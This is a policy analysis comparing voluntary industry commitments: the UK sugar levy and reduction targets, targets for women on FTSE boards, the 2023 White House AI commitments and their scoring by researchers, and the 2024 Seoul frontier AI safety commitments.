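### The soft drinks levy

The government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. The rates were 18p a litre for drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24p for those with at least 8. A company selling 100 million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams would owe £24 million. Cutting the sugar to 8.5 grams would not reduce that bill, but cutting it below 5 would eliminate it. The levy therefore gave companies a strong reason to make one large cut, and two years to do it before they had to pay.

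| Product | Pressure on companies | Change in average sugar content, 2015 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Tax | −46% |
| Pre-packed milk drinks | Request, with a threat of the tax | −29.7% (from 2017) |
| Breakfast cereals | Request | −14.9% |
| Yogurts and fromage frais | Request | −13.5% |
| Biscuits | Request | −3.1% |
| Sweets | Request | −2.8% |
| Chocolate | Request | −0.9% |

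The pandemic did not cause the fall in the sugar content of soft drinks, since Public Health England had already reported a 44 per cent drop by 2019. Sales of drinks covered by the levy rose by 21.3 per cent, while sales of those with more than 8 grams of sugar fell by more than half. Multiplying the change in sales by the change in sugar content suggests that the total sugar sold in these drinks fell by about a third.

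The difference between 46 and 3.5 per cent is partly due to sugar being easier to replace in soft drinks than in biscuits or chocolate, and not only to the advantage of a tax over a request. A soft drink is mostly water, and a manufacturer can replace the sugar with a tiny amount of sweetener. Many companies had sold diet versions for decades. In a biscuit or a chocolate bar, sugar also provides bulk and texture, so the manufacturer has to replace it with another bulky ingredient. If that ingredient is fat, the product may have just as many calories. Food law also restricts the use of sweeteners in cakes and biscuits.

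Food manufacturers have long made this argument, and the results by category support it. Companies got much closer to the shared 20 per cent target in yogurt and cereal than in chocolate. A tax on chocolate at the levy's rates might have raised prices more than it changed recipes. But technical limits do not explain the whole shortfall, since even the yogurt and cereal makers missed the target. A company that could not change a recipe could also have sold smaller portions or promoted its less sugary products.

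Milk drinks are a closer comparison because they are also liquids. The levy originally exempted them, and in 2018 the government asked manufacturers to voluntarily cut the sugar in them by 20 per cent by 2021. According to Sustain, the government warned manufacturers that they would have to pay the levy if they missed the target. Manufacturers cut sugar in pre-packed milk drinks by 29.7 per cent in three years. The official figures for milk drinks count only added sugar, whereas those for yogurt include the natural sugar in milk, which makes the yogurt cuts look smaller by comparison.

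The milk drinks result is what Segerson and Miceli's model would predict, since the threat was specific and the government had already shown it was willing to tax drinks. By contrast, a biscuit maker who missed the target had no particular law to fear. The threat cannot explain all of the difference, though, because milk drinks are also easier to reformulate than biscuits. Blended juices are hard to reformulate because most of their sugar comes from the fruit itself, and their sugar content fell by just 2.8 per cent against a target of only 5 per cent.

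### From requests to rules

In November 2025 the government announced that from January 2028 the levy would start at 4.5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres instead of 5, and would also cover milk drinks with added sugar. Manufacturers of these milk drinks lost their exemption even though they had beaten the voluntary target on pre-packed drinks. Their earlier sugar cuts still help them, because drinks with little enough sugar will not be taxed. But other companies may now be slower to believe that they can avoid a tax by meeting a voluntary target.

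The government's July 2025 health plan promised to make large food businesses report how healthy their sales were and meet targets for improving them. This would avoid some of the problems with the sugar programme, because a company could make progress by changing its recipes or by selling more of its healthier products. Competitors would also have the same obligation. By 12 November 2026 the government had not yet published its consultation on the policy, and 68 health organisations and experts wrote to the health secretary to complain, according to Obesity Health Alliance's *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time* (2026).

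How demanding any such target is will depend on how "healthy" is defined. The government published a stricter scoring system for food in January 2026 but has yet to apply it to its rules on advertising and promotions. Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) checked 68 products on end-of-aisle displays in one Tesco store and estimated that 45 of them would pass the old system and fail the new one. One store is weak evidence about the whole market, but the sales a company can count as healthy could differ greatly between the two systems.

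West's *Leading manufacturers commit to reporting on healthy food sales* (2026) reports that in September 2026 five large manufacturers promised to report their healthy food sales from 2027, without waiting for a legal requirement. The group included Danone and Carlsberg, according to Bhowmik's *Danone, Intersnack to report on "healthy food" sales in UK* (2026). FoodNavigator's *Carlsberg Britvic and Danone spearhead calls for mandatory health reporting in UK* (2026) adds that both companies want reporting to be compulsory. They have good reason to, since a company that publishes its figures alone invites criticism that competitors that don't publish avoid. The five companies made their promise more than a year after the government had announced a law, so it is better evidence of how firms prepare for regulation than of how they respond to a voluntary request.

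## Women on the boards of British companies

Companies in the FTSE 100, the 100 largest on the London Stock Exchange, beat the British government's 2011 target for women on their boards, whereas food manufacturers missed its sugar target by a wide margin. In February 2011, a government-commissioned review led by Lord Davies, a former chairman of the bank Standard Chartered, asked FTSE 100 companies to make at least 25 per cent of their directors women by 2015. Women's share of board seats rose from 12.5 per cent at the time to 26.1 per cent by October 2015, according to the Davies Review's *Improving the Gender Balance on British Boards* (2015).

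Nearly all the gains were in non-executive seats. Non-executive directors work part-time and oversee the managers, while executive directors run the company.

### Three targets in fifteen years

The ten recommendations of 2011, which the FTSE Women Leaders Review reproduces, called on the chairs of the FTSE 350 (the FTSE 100 and the next 250 companies) to announce by September the share of women they were aiming for on their boards, without requiring companies to sign anything. They also included yearly disclosure and a change to the corporate governance code, which companies must follow or explain why they have not. The government's announcement, *FTSE 100 companies should aim for 25% women board members*, added that headhunters should draw up their own voluntary code.

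In 2015 the Davies Review proposed a new target of 33 per cent for the whole FTSE 350 by 2020, and a successor review set a target of 40 per cent by the end of 2025. The yearly figures come from the FTSE Women Leaders Review's *Achieving Gender Balance* (2026).

| Year | Women on FTSE 100 boards | Women on FTSE 350 boards | Non-executive seats, FTSE 350 | Executive seats, FTSE 350 | Women chief executives, FTSE 350 |
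|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 12% | 4.6% | – |
| 2012 | 15.0% | 11.5% | 15% | 5.2% | – |
| 2013 | 17.3% | 14.7% | 18% | 5.5% | – |
| 2014 | 20.7% | 17.4% | 22% | 5.9% | – |
| 2015 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 27% | 6.7% | – |
| 2016 | 26.6% | 23.0% | 28% | 7.7% | 18 |
| 2018 | 30.2% | 26.7% | 33% | 7.7% | 12 |
| 2020 | 36.2% | 34.3% | 40% | 12.1% | 17 |
| 2022 | 40.5% | 40.2% | 47% | 13.8% | 21 |
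| 2024 | 44.7% | 43.4% | 50% | 15.6% | 19 |
| 2025 | 44.4% | 42.7% | 49% | 15.4% | 21 |

The FTSE 350 therefore met the third target three years early. But these figures are averages, and many companies fell short. Only 55 of the FTSE 100 had reached 25 per cent by October 2015. In 2025, 240 of the FTSE 350 had at least 40 per cent women on their boards, down from 257 a year earlier.

### Changing who filled the vacancies

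Before 2011, women received only about one in seven new FTSE 100 board appointments. Davies's team worked out the 25 per cent target by keeping the usual turnover of directors and assuming that one in three appointments would go to women. The arithmetic is simple:

yearly rise = turnover × (women's share of appointments − women's share of departures)

About 15 per cent of seats changed hands each year, and women received 31 per cent of appointments. If departing directors resembled the boards of six years earlier, as the review's projections assume, about 11 per cent of them were women. Women's share of seats would then have risen by 0.15 × (31 − 11), or 3 percentage points a year, which is almost exactly the actual rise. If women had still received only one in seven appointments, the rise would have been about half a point a year.

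Anyone could work out the share of women on a company's board from a list of its directors, so companies could not easily misreport it, whereas the car industry's laboratory tests left room for manipulation. The Davies Review ranked every FTSE 350 company and named those that still had all-male boards. Publication alone had achieved little before there was a target to judge companies against. Britain had monitored women on boards since the late 1990s, as Doldor points out, but their share of FTSE 100 board seats rose only from 9.4 per cent in 2004 to 12.5 per cent in 2010, according to LSE's *Women on company boards*. At that pace, women would have needed more than 70 years to hold as many seats as men.

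The campaign appealed first to company chairs, who have a strong say in appointments. A few respected chairmen took it up early and pressed others to follow. One told the review that "nobody wants to be left out", which suggests that chairs cared at least as much about other chairs' opinions as about the public's. A year after the request, 17 FTSE 100 companies had reached 25 per cent, up from 12, according to the government's progress report *Women on Boards*.

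Headhunters mattered because they draw up the lists of candidates. Nine headhunting firms drafted a code in 2011, and more than 80 eventually endorsed it. A stricter version in 2014 accredited only firms that could show that women received at least a third of their FTSE 350 board appointments and that they had helped women win their first such seat. The code gave headhunters a commercial reason to look beyond familiar candidates.

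Boards widened their search only to a limited extent. Of 210 women who joined FTSE 100 boards between 2011 and 2015, 22 per cent had never sat on a listed company's board. But 84 per cent of the women's past employment was in companies or professional firms, and boards largely ignored the academics, civil servants and entrepreneurs whom Davies had also recommended. About 13 per cent of women directors held more than one FTSE 100 seat, compared with 11 per cent of men, contrary to fears that the same few women would take all the seats.

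Investors contributed less than Davies had expected. In 2014 Legal & General's investment arm wrote to the chairs of the 26 FTSE 250 companies that still had all-male boards, asking to meet. Twelve agreed, and the firm later voted against eight chairs. But the review concluded in 2015 that investors as a whole had not yet built serious momentum.

Companies also had reason to fear a compulsory quota, which the European Commission was considering. *Women on Boards Quotas, Targets, and Their Unintended Effects* (Chambers, 2023) describes the British target as the government's alternative to such a quota. One chairman recalled the campaign's message as "let's work together to avoid quotas". The threat was real but uncertain, since the British government opposed a European quota. The Commission proposed one in 2012, but member states did not agree on it until 2022, after Britain had left the EU.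 Women's share of FTSE 100 seats rose by almost 10 percentage points between 2016, when Britain voted to leave, and 2020, so fear of a European quota cannot explain the later gains.

### How much would have happened anyway

Marques and Pascaru, in *Voluntary gender diversity targets and their impact on firm performance*, found a significant rise in women on FTSE 350 boards between 2012 and 2018. But the government made its request to every large listed company, including all those in their sample, so there were no similar British companies without a request to compare them with.

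Chambers provides a rough comparison group in the FTSE Small Cap index, whose smaller listed companies had no numerical target. The sample excludes investment trusts and follows companies that were listed in 2011, so its figures differ slightly from the official ones.

| | 2008 | 2010 | 2015 | Yearly rise before the call | Yearly rise after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100 | 11.6% | 13.0% | 25.6% | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |
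| FTSE 250 | 5.7% | 7.5% | 20.0% | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| FTSE Small Cap | 5.2% | 6.2% | 12.7% | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |

At its earlier pace, the FTSE 100 would have gained about 3.6 points in five years. It gained 12.5, so up to about 9 points may be due to the call. But smaller companies also gained about 4 points more than their earlier pace implied. If they did so for unrelated reasons, such as changing attitudes, the call accounts for only about 5 points of the FTSE 100's rise. If they were copying the larger companies or using the same headhunters, the figure is closer to 9. Either way, the effect is among the larger ones that a voluntary call has produced, although the earlier pace is estimated from only two years.

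The evidence is weaker for the years after 2020. Women's share of FTSE 350 seats rose by 8.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2025. In the United States, where the federal government set no target, women's share of seats at Russell 3000 companies rose by 7.5 points, from 22.6 to 30.1 per cent, according to 5050WOB's *2026 State of Board Leadership* (2026). The American companies started from a lower level, which left them more room to improve, and some had faced a Californian quota that was later overturned. Even so, the comparison suggests that many British boards would have continued to add women without a 40 per cent target.

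Neither country's gains look secure. The American share fell to 29.2 per cent in 2026, after women's share of new appointments dropped from 41 to 23 per cent in four years. In Britain, women's share of FTSE 350 board appointments fell from 46 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2025.

### Targets against quotas

In 2003 Norway passed the first national quota for women on company boards, requiring 40 per cent. Women's share rose from 16 per cent in 2004 to 40 per cent in 2008. The FTSE 350 took eight or nine years to make the same increase.

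France offers a closer comparison because it passed a quota in 2011, the year of Davies's request. Women held 39 per cent of seats at French listed companies by 2017, a level the FTSE 350 reached about five years later. But women on French boards gained less access to the most influential committees, those that monitor management, than women on British boards did. This may be because a company forced to fill a quota can do so without giving the new directors much power. The finding rests on comparing changes in the two countries, so other differences between their boards may also have contributed.

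By 2025 the gap in overall numbers had closed. The figures below are for each country's leading share index, and the later figures for the other countries are from January 2026.

| Country | Approach | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Quota | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| Britain (FTSE 100) | Voluntary | 26.1% | 44.4% |
| Norway | Quota | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| Sweden | Voluntary | 32.6% | 38.7% |
| Finland | Voluntary | 29.4% | 38.5% |
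| Germany | Quota | 21.3% | 35.1% |

The FTSE Women Leaders Review calls such rankings clear evidence that the voluntary approach works. They show that a country can reach about 40 per cent without a quota, but Sweden and Finland also relied on voluntary measures and progressed much more slowly after 2015. Britain's approach has also become less voluntary since 2022, when stock market rules began requiring listed companies to state whether women hold 40 per cent of their board seats and to explain why if they do not. The FTSE 350 had nearly reached that level already, so the rule can explain little of the rise.

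Both quotas and targets may encourage companies to stop adding women to their boards once they comply. In Norway, which has a quota, women's share of board seats was 41.6 per cent in 2008 and 41.5 per cent in 2021. Chambers tested for the same effect in Britain by comparing FTSE 350 companies just above and just below their target, using targets of 25 per cent for the FTSE 100 and 22 per cent for the FTSE 250. Companies just above the target were 41 per cent less likely to appoint another woman than those just below it.

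The method assumes that companies on either side of the target are otherwise alike, which is doubtful when boards are so small. On an eight-person board, one woman is 12.5 per cent and two are 25 per cent, so no such board can be just below the target. But the national figures fit Chambers's finding. Women's share of FTSE 100 seats rose by about 3 points a year until the companies met the first target, and by less than 1 point a year over the next two years. The British government could respond by setting a higher target.

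### The seats that hardly changed

Between 2011 and 2015 the number of women on FTSE 100 boards grew by 151. Of these, 143 were non-executives and only eight were executives. In Chambers's sample of FTSE 350 companies, the number with a woman chief executive was 12 in both 2011 and 2015.

The longer record is only a little better. By 2025 women held 15.4 per cent of executive seats on FTSE 350 boards, more than three times their share in 2011. The number of women in those seats doubled, from 45 to 90, and the rest of the increase in their share came from companies removing about two-fifths of executive seats from their boards. Women led 21 FTSE 350 companies in 2025 (8 per cent of those with a chief executive), up from 18 in 2016.

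Companies also tended to choose the easiest way to comply. From 2021 the government-backed review asked each company to have a woman in at least one of four senior roles: chair, senior independent director, chief executive or finance director. The senior independent director is a non-executive who advises the chair and hears shareholders' concerns. Over the next four years, the number of women in that role rose from 115 to 209. The number of women rose by 11 among chairs, five among finance directors and three among chief executives.

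### Why the request was cheap to meet

The average FTSE 100 company needed only one or two more women on a board of about 11. With normal turnover, it had around seven vacancies to fill before the deadline, so it did not have to dismiss anyone or create a new post. Appointing a woman cost no more in fees than appointing a man. Companies could also find enough qualified women, because a non-executive can come from another company or from retirement, whereas a chief executive has usually spent decades rising through management.

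Companies also did not lose business to rivals by acting first. The main obstacle was a preference for familiar candidates, which a target, a public ranking and a headhunter's list can overcome without changing what a company makes or sells. By contrast, a carmaker that cuts emissions or a confectioner that removes sugar may face higher costs or lose customers. The success of the 25 per cent target is therefore good evidence that a public request can change a habit when the change costs companies little, but weak evidence that it can persuade them to give up much revenue or delay a product.

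The same companies responded more slowly when the request was harder. The 40 per cent target for 2025 also covered leadership, meaning the executive committee and the managers who report to it. Women's share of these jobs rose substantially, from 24.5 per cent in 2017 to 35.9 per cent in 2025, but fell short of the target. Only 31 per cent of companies met the target for leadership, compared with 69 per cent for boards.

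The campaign has also had little success with Britain's 50 largest private companies, which it added in 2021. It publishes each company's figures and asks for the same 40 per cent target, yet women's share of their board seats fell from 31.8 per cent in 2022 to 30.1 per cent in 2025. These companies have no stock market investors to answer to. They also have fewer of the part-time posts through which listed companies met their targets, because more than half of their board seats are executive.

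## The White House commitments of 2023 on AI

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 contained no numerical target or deadline, and the White House didn't set up a way of checking them. Compliance is therefore harder to measure than the number of women on a company's board. Researchers later scored the 16 signatories on what they had published about their own conduct. The scores differ greatly between companies, though signing is probably not the reason.

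### From four chief executives to sixteen companies

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commerce secretary and the national security adviser also attended (White House, 2023). Harris told the executives that companies had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility for the safety of their products. She looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come", according to GovCon Wire's *Vice President Kamala Harris, Tech Industry CEOs Meet to Discuss AI Safety*.

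Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, the four companies signed the commitments along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Eight more signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. By then the administration had consulted 20 other governments, including Japan and Kenya, about the commitments. Apple joined on 26 July 2024, as GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden's pledge* reported, after announcing its own AI features for phones and computers.

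Elon Musk's company xAI never appeared on the list of signatories. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 election, could not establish whether xAI had refused or the White House had never asked. The administration announced only acceptances, so a company could refuse without the public knowing. That must have weakened the pressure on reluctant companies to sign.

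### What they promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) contains eight commitments. In the first, companies promised to red-team new models, which means having their own staff and independent experts try to make the models do harm. The tests would look at risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, bias and a model's ability to copy itself. In the second, companies promised to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so.

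Two commitments concern security. Companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, usually through a "bug bounty" that pays for each valid report.

The remaining four commitments are about public trust. Companies would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations and safety test results. They would prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Finally, they would build AI systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change, which most of them already wanted to do.

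Some of the commitments are fairly precise, such as the one on model weights, which lists three security measures. But companies also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done.

The commitments also leave out the hardest decisions. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that they do not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without violating the commitments. Nor do they cover when companies should let the public download a model's weights. Meta did this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant. A text that settled this question could hardly have won all seven signatures, a weakness of unanimous agreements that Manzini's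 bargaining model predicts.

### Which models counted

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the existing models that a new one would have to surpass. These provisions therefore did not cover the products the companies were already selling.

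It is unclear whether the "current" frontier means the frontier in July 2023 or at the date of each new release. If it means July 2023, the commitments would gradually cover every leading company's new models. If it means the date of each release, they would cover only a model that surpassed all its rivals, so a company in second place could keep releasing models that the commitments did not cover.

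The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more capable than a company's own most advanced model, while the July version covered only those beyond the industry frontier. Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on some measure of ability, and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 70, the September version covers it but the July version does not. Without the change, some of the eight new signatories might never have produced a model covered by the commitments.

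Both versions exempt a model that is weaker than the company's best, even if it is cheap and millions of people use it. Neither explains how to measure which model is "overall more powerful".

The September version also added qualifications. Companies would red-team and share information only in ways consistent with privacy laws and their contracts, and would examine the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The relevance condition is reasonable for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but each company decides which risks are relevant.

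In both versions, the companies intend to keep their commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The commitments have no expiry date, so they continue indefinitely if no such regulations are introduced. The text does not specify whose regulations would count or how many of the eight subjects they would have to cover.

### Scoring the signatories

Wang and colleagues answered their 30 yes-or-no questions about each company using only documents the company itself had released by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and newspaper reports. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship model.

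Two of the researchers independently answered all 480 questions, 30 for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the other 117. Two people who each answered yes at random about half the time would agree on around 50 per cent. The researchers attribute many of their disagreements to ambiguous wording.

The average score was between 52 and 54 per cent, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

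| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

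The top score is inflated because companies whose models don't produce audio or images received full marks by default. The eight companies whose models do averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result on any commitment.

The commitment to report publicly is the fairest test of whether companies kept their word, since a company that publishes nothing has broken that commitment. Companies did best where the commitment matched their commercial interest. All 16 companies described what their systems could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that covered severe risks such as biological weapons.

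### How the score for weight security works

For most of the other commitments, a company could keep its promise without publishing anything. The commitment on model weights shows how much this matters. Wang and colleagues turned it into three questions:

1. Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment?
2. Does it have a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal them?
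3. Does it limit access to staff who need it for their work?

General statements about cybersecurity did not earn a point.

Anthropic received two points out of three. It had described specific measures for protecting model weights, including controls that require two people to act together, and its safety policy referred to an insider risk programme. It did not earn the third point because the policy discussed access controls without specifying that they covered the weights. OpenAI also received two points, for its secure research environments and for an internal system that controls who can reach the weights. The researchers found no evidence that OpenAI had an insider threat programme. Nvidia sells this kind of protection to customers but received no points, because it had not clearly disclosed using it for its own models.

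The table gives two averages because Palantir is counted in two ways. The researchers gave it full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models, and this makes the average 23 per cent. In the paper's abstract, Palantir is counted as scoring zero, so the average is 17 per cent and 11 companies score zero.

A company that scored zero may have had good reason not to disclose its security measures, since the details could help thieves, as the researchers acknowledge. Meta also scored zero, but it publishes the weights of its main models, so it has much less to protect after releasing them. The points that companies did earn are also uncertain, because nobody inspected their systems to confirm what they had written.

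More importantly, OpenAI's two points are for what it had disclosed by the end of 2024, whether or not it changed anything after signing. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so it cannot show whether the White House's call affected what companies did.

### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. The first group had less than two extra months to act, and both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were better aligned with the commitments. If so, most of the gap would be a selection effect.

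Inflection's score supports this explanation, although one company is weak evidence. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37 per cent, below the average for companies that signed in September. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so the company was no longer much of a competitor in building advanced models.

The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, by the end of 2024. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the ten companies outside it. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that circulates information about risks. That accounts for at most 7 percentage points of the gap. More of it probably comes from differences in the kind of company. The White House gave all of them nearly the same list of commitments,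 but the members are large or well-funded model developers, whereas some of the others mainly sell software or data services.

### The case against the commitments

Critics doubt that the commitments changed much, since companies were already doing many of the things on the list. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and it launched its bug bounty in April, three months before signing. Wang and colleagues' search went back to the beginning of 2023, so measures that predated the commitments could still earn points, and OpenAI received full marks for its bounty. OpenAI's announcement, *Moving AI governance forward*, presented the signing as part of the company's ongoing collaboration with governments.

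After a year, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, the magazine found more red-teaming and watermarking but could not tell what the commitments themselves had changed.

Vague wording makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise. For example, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment even though they excluded jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with including them. Because two careful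 assessments disagreed about something as concrete as a bug bounty, a score for a vaguer commitment such as "advancing privacy" deserves little weight.

The text also doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so a company can rush its testing and still truthfully report that it red-teamed a model. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

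The free-rider problem also remains. David Evan Harris (2024), who had worked at Meta, told a Senate committee about Facebook's decision in 2018 to show users fewer viral videos. TikTok supplied them instead, and Facebook and Instagram later had to compete with very similar videos. Harris considered the White House commitments positive but insufficient. His example fits the prisoner's dilemma, but it applies more to a promise to delay a product, which the White House never requested, than to a promise to publish test results, which is a small burden for a company.

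### The case for them

Defenders mostly concede that the commitments were weak but argue that they were a useful start. The White House obtained them within three months of its first meeting with the chief executives, while a law would have taken much longer. The law firm DWT concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that they provided "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. The think tank CNAS (2023) welcomed the emphasis on outside testing, because there was no simple way to discover everything dangerous a model could do. The Center for AI Safety, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, hoped the promises would lead to binding ones.

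A list of existing practices can also be useful, because bad publicity and the law on deceptive claims make it harder for a company to drop one quietly. But this works only if outsiders can see what the company is doing. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), published on the day of the announcement, some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold companies to account.

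Some companies published progress updates, including Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024. Anthropic created a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done to meet each one. These documents are among the clearest effects of the call, since without it there would have been no White House commitments to report on. They are still self-assessments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of their claims. Meta, for instance, counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

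The defenders' stronger argument is that governments and companies built on the commitments. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, told an industry audience in 2024 that the commitments had been a foundation for work with policymakers in the United States and abroad.

### The Forum, the executive order and later codes

The first new institution to follow the commitments was the Frontier Model Forum, founded on 26 July 2023 to develop safety standards and share good practice. Its founders were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four companies at the May meeting. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders had promised to establish or join such a forum only five days before the launch. That was hardly enough time to organise it, so they had probably planned it while negotiating the commitments. The promise may therefore have been as much a result of those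 plans as a cause of the Forum.

The White House's call for commitments may have made the Frontier Model Forum easier to found. Ee and O'Brien suggest that the White House's endorsement of information sharing may have eased concerns about antitrust law. The Forum has since published technical reports on how companies can put their safety policies into practice. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much sensitive information its members exchange.

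Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 turned some of the voluntary commitments into legal duties. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their red-teaming results and how they protected the model weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. No known model had used that many at the time, so this part of the order, like the commitments, applied mainly to future models.

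Administration officials said that the commitments had laid the groundwork for the executive order. The commitments probably influenced the order's content more than the decision to issue it, since the White House was already preparing an order when it announced them. In September the White House described the commitments as an "important bridge to government action". The order is evidence that the companies' promises did not satisfy the administration. But Congress passed no general law on the safety of advanced models while Biden was in office, and nobody can tell whether the commitments made legislators feel less urgency.

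The order also makes the effect of the commitments harder to measure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received a point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The administration announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order. Every signatory received a point for joining a forum because the institute's consortium counted as one, even if the company had joined no other. By the end of 2024, companies were responding to a new government body and a legal duty as well as to their own promises.

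Later voluntary codes borrowed heavily from the White House commitments. In its October 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asked developers to report their systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", a phrase that appears almost word for word in the White House text. The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 repeat the promise on model weights just as closely. This repetition spares international companies from having to satisfy several different lists and lets each new negotiation begin with terms that companies have already accepted, but it can also carry vague wording from one code to the next.

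The White House improved on its 2023 approach in September 2024, when it obtained commitments from companies to combat AI-generated sexual images made without consent. Meta and Microsoft committed to different tasks because they run different services, which is one of the changes Wang and colleagues recommend.

### After the order's repeal

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The commitments remained in place because they were the companies' own and did not depend on government action. But the threat of regulation had weakened, and the theory of voluntary agreements predicts that companies take their promises less seriously when that happens.

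Before the inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce made general statements about responsible AI or working with the government. In February 2025, Amazon told the Brennan Center (2025) more explicitly that it was still investing in safety "in line with those commitments". One expert told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered. If that is right, it also supports the critics, because companies that would continue this work without White House pressure might have started it without that pressure too.

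The federal government's lack of interest had ended by 2026, when, according to The Week's *AI*, the Trump administration was considering new oversight of AI. The administration later made its own call for voluntary commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The grades depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and none was a known signatory of the 2023 commitments. Signatories may be more willing to answer outsiders' questions, but the White House had sought promises mainly from American companies that were already talking to it, which could also explain the difference.

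## The international AI calls of Seoul and Paris

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies repeated most of the commitments the White House had obtained in 2023 and added one that outsiders could check. Before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a frontier safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Ten of the 16 published one by then, three of them before the May 2024 announcement. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which followed in November 2026, has fewer signatories and no deadline.

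### Sixteen companies and one deadline

An earlier promise had shown the value of commitments that can be checked. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access.

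Nine of the 16 Seoul signatories had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI and six from outside the United States: Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. Four more companies joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The British government added them to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

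*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) sets out three outcomes: companies are to manage the risks of their most advanced models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about it with governments and the public.

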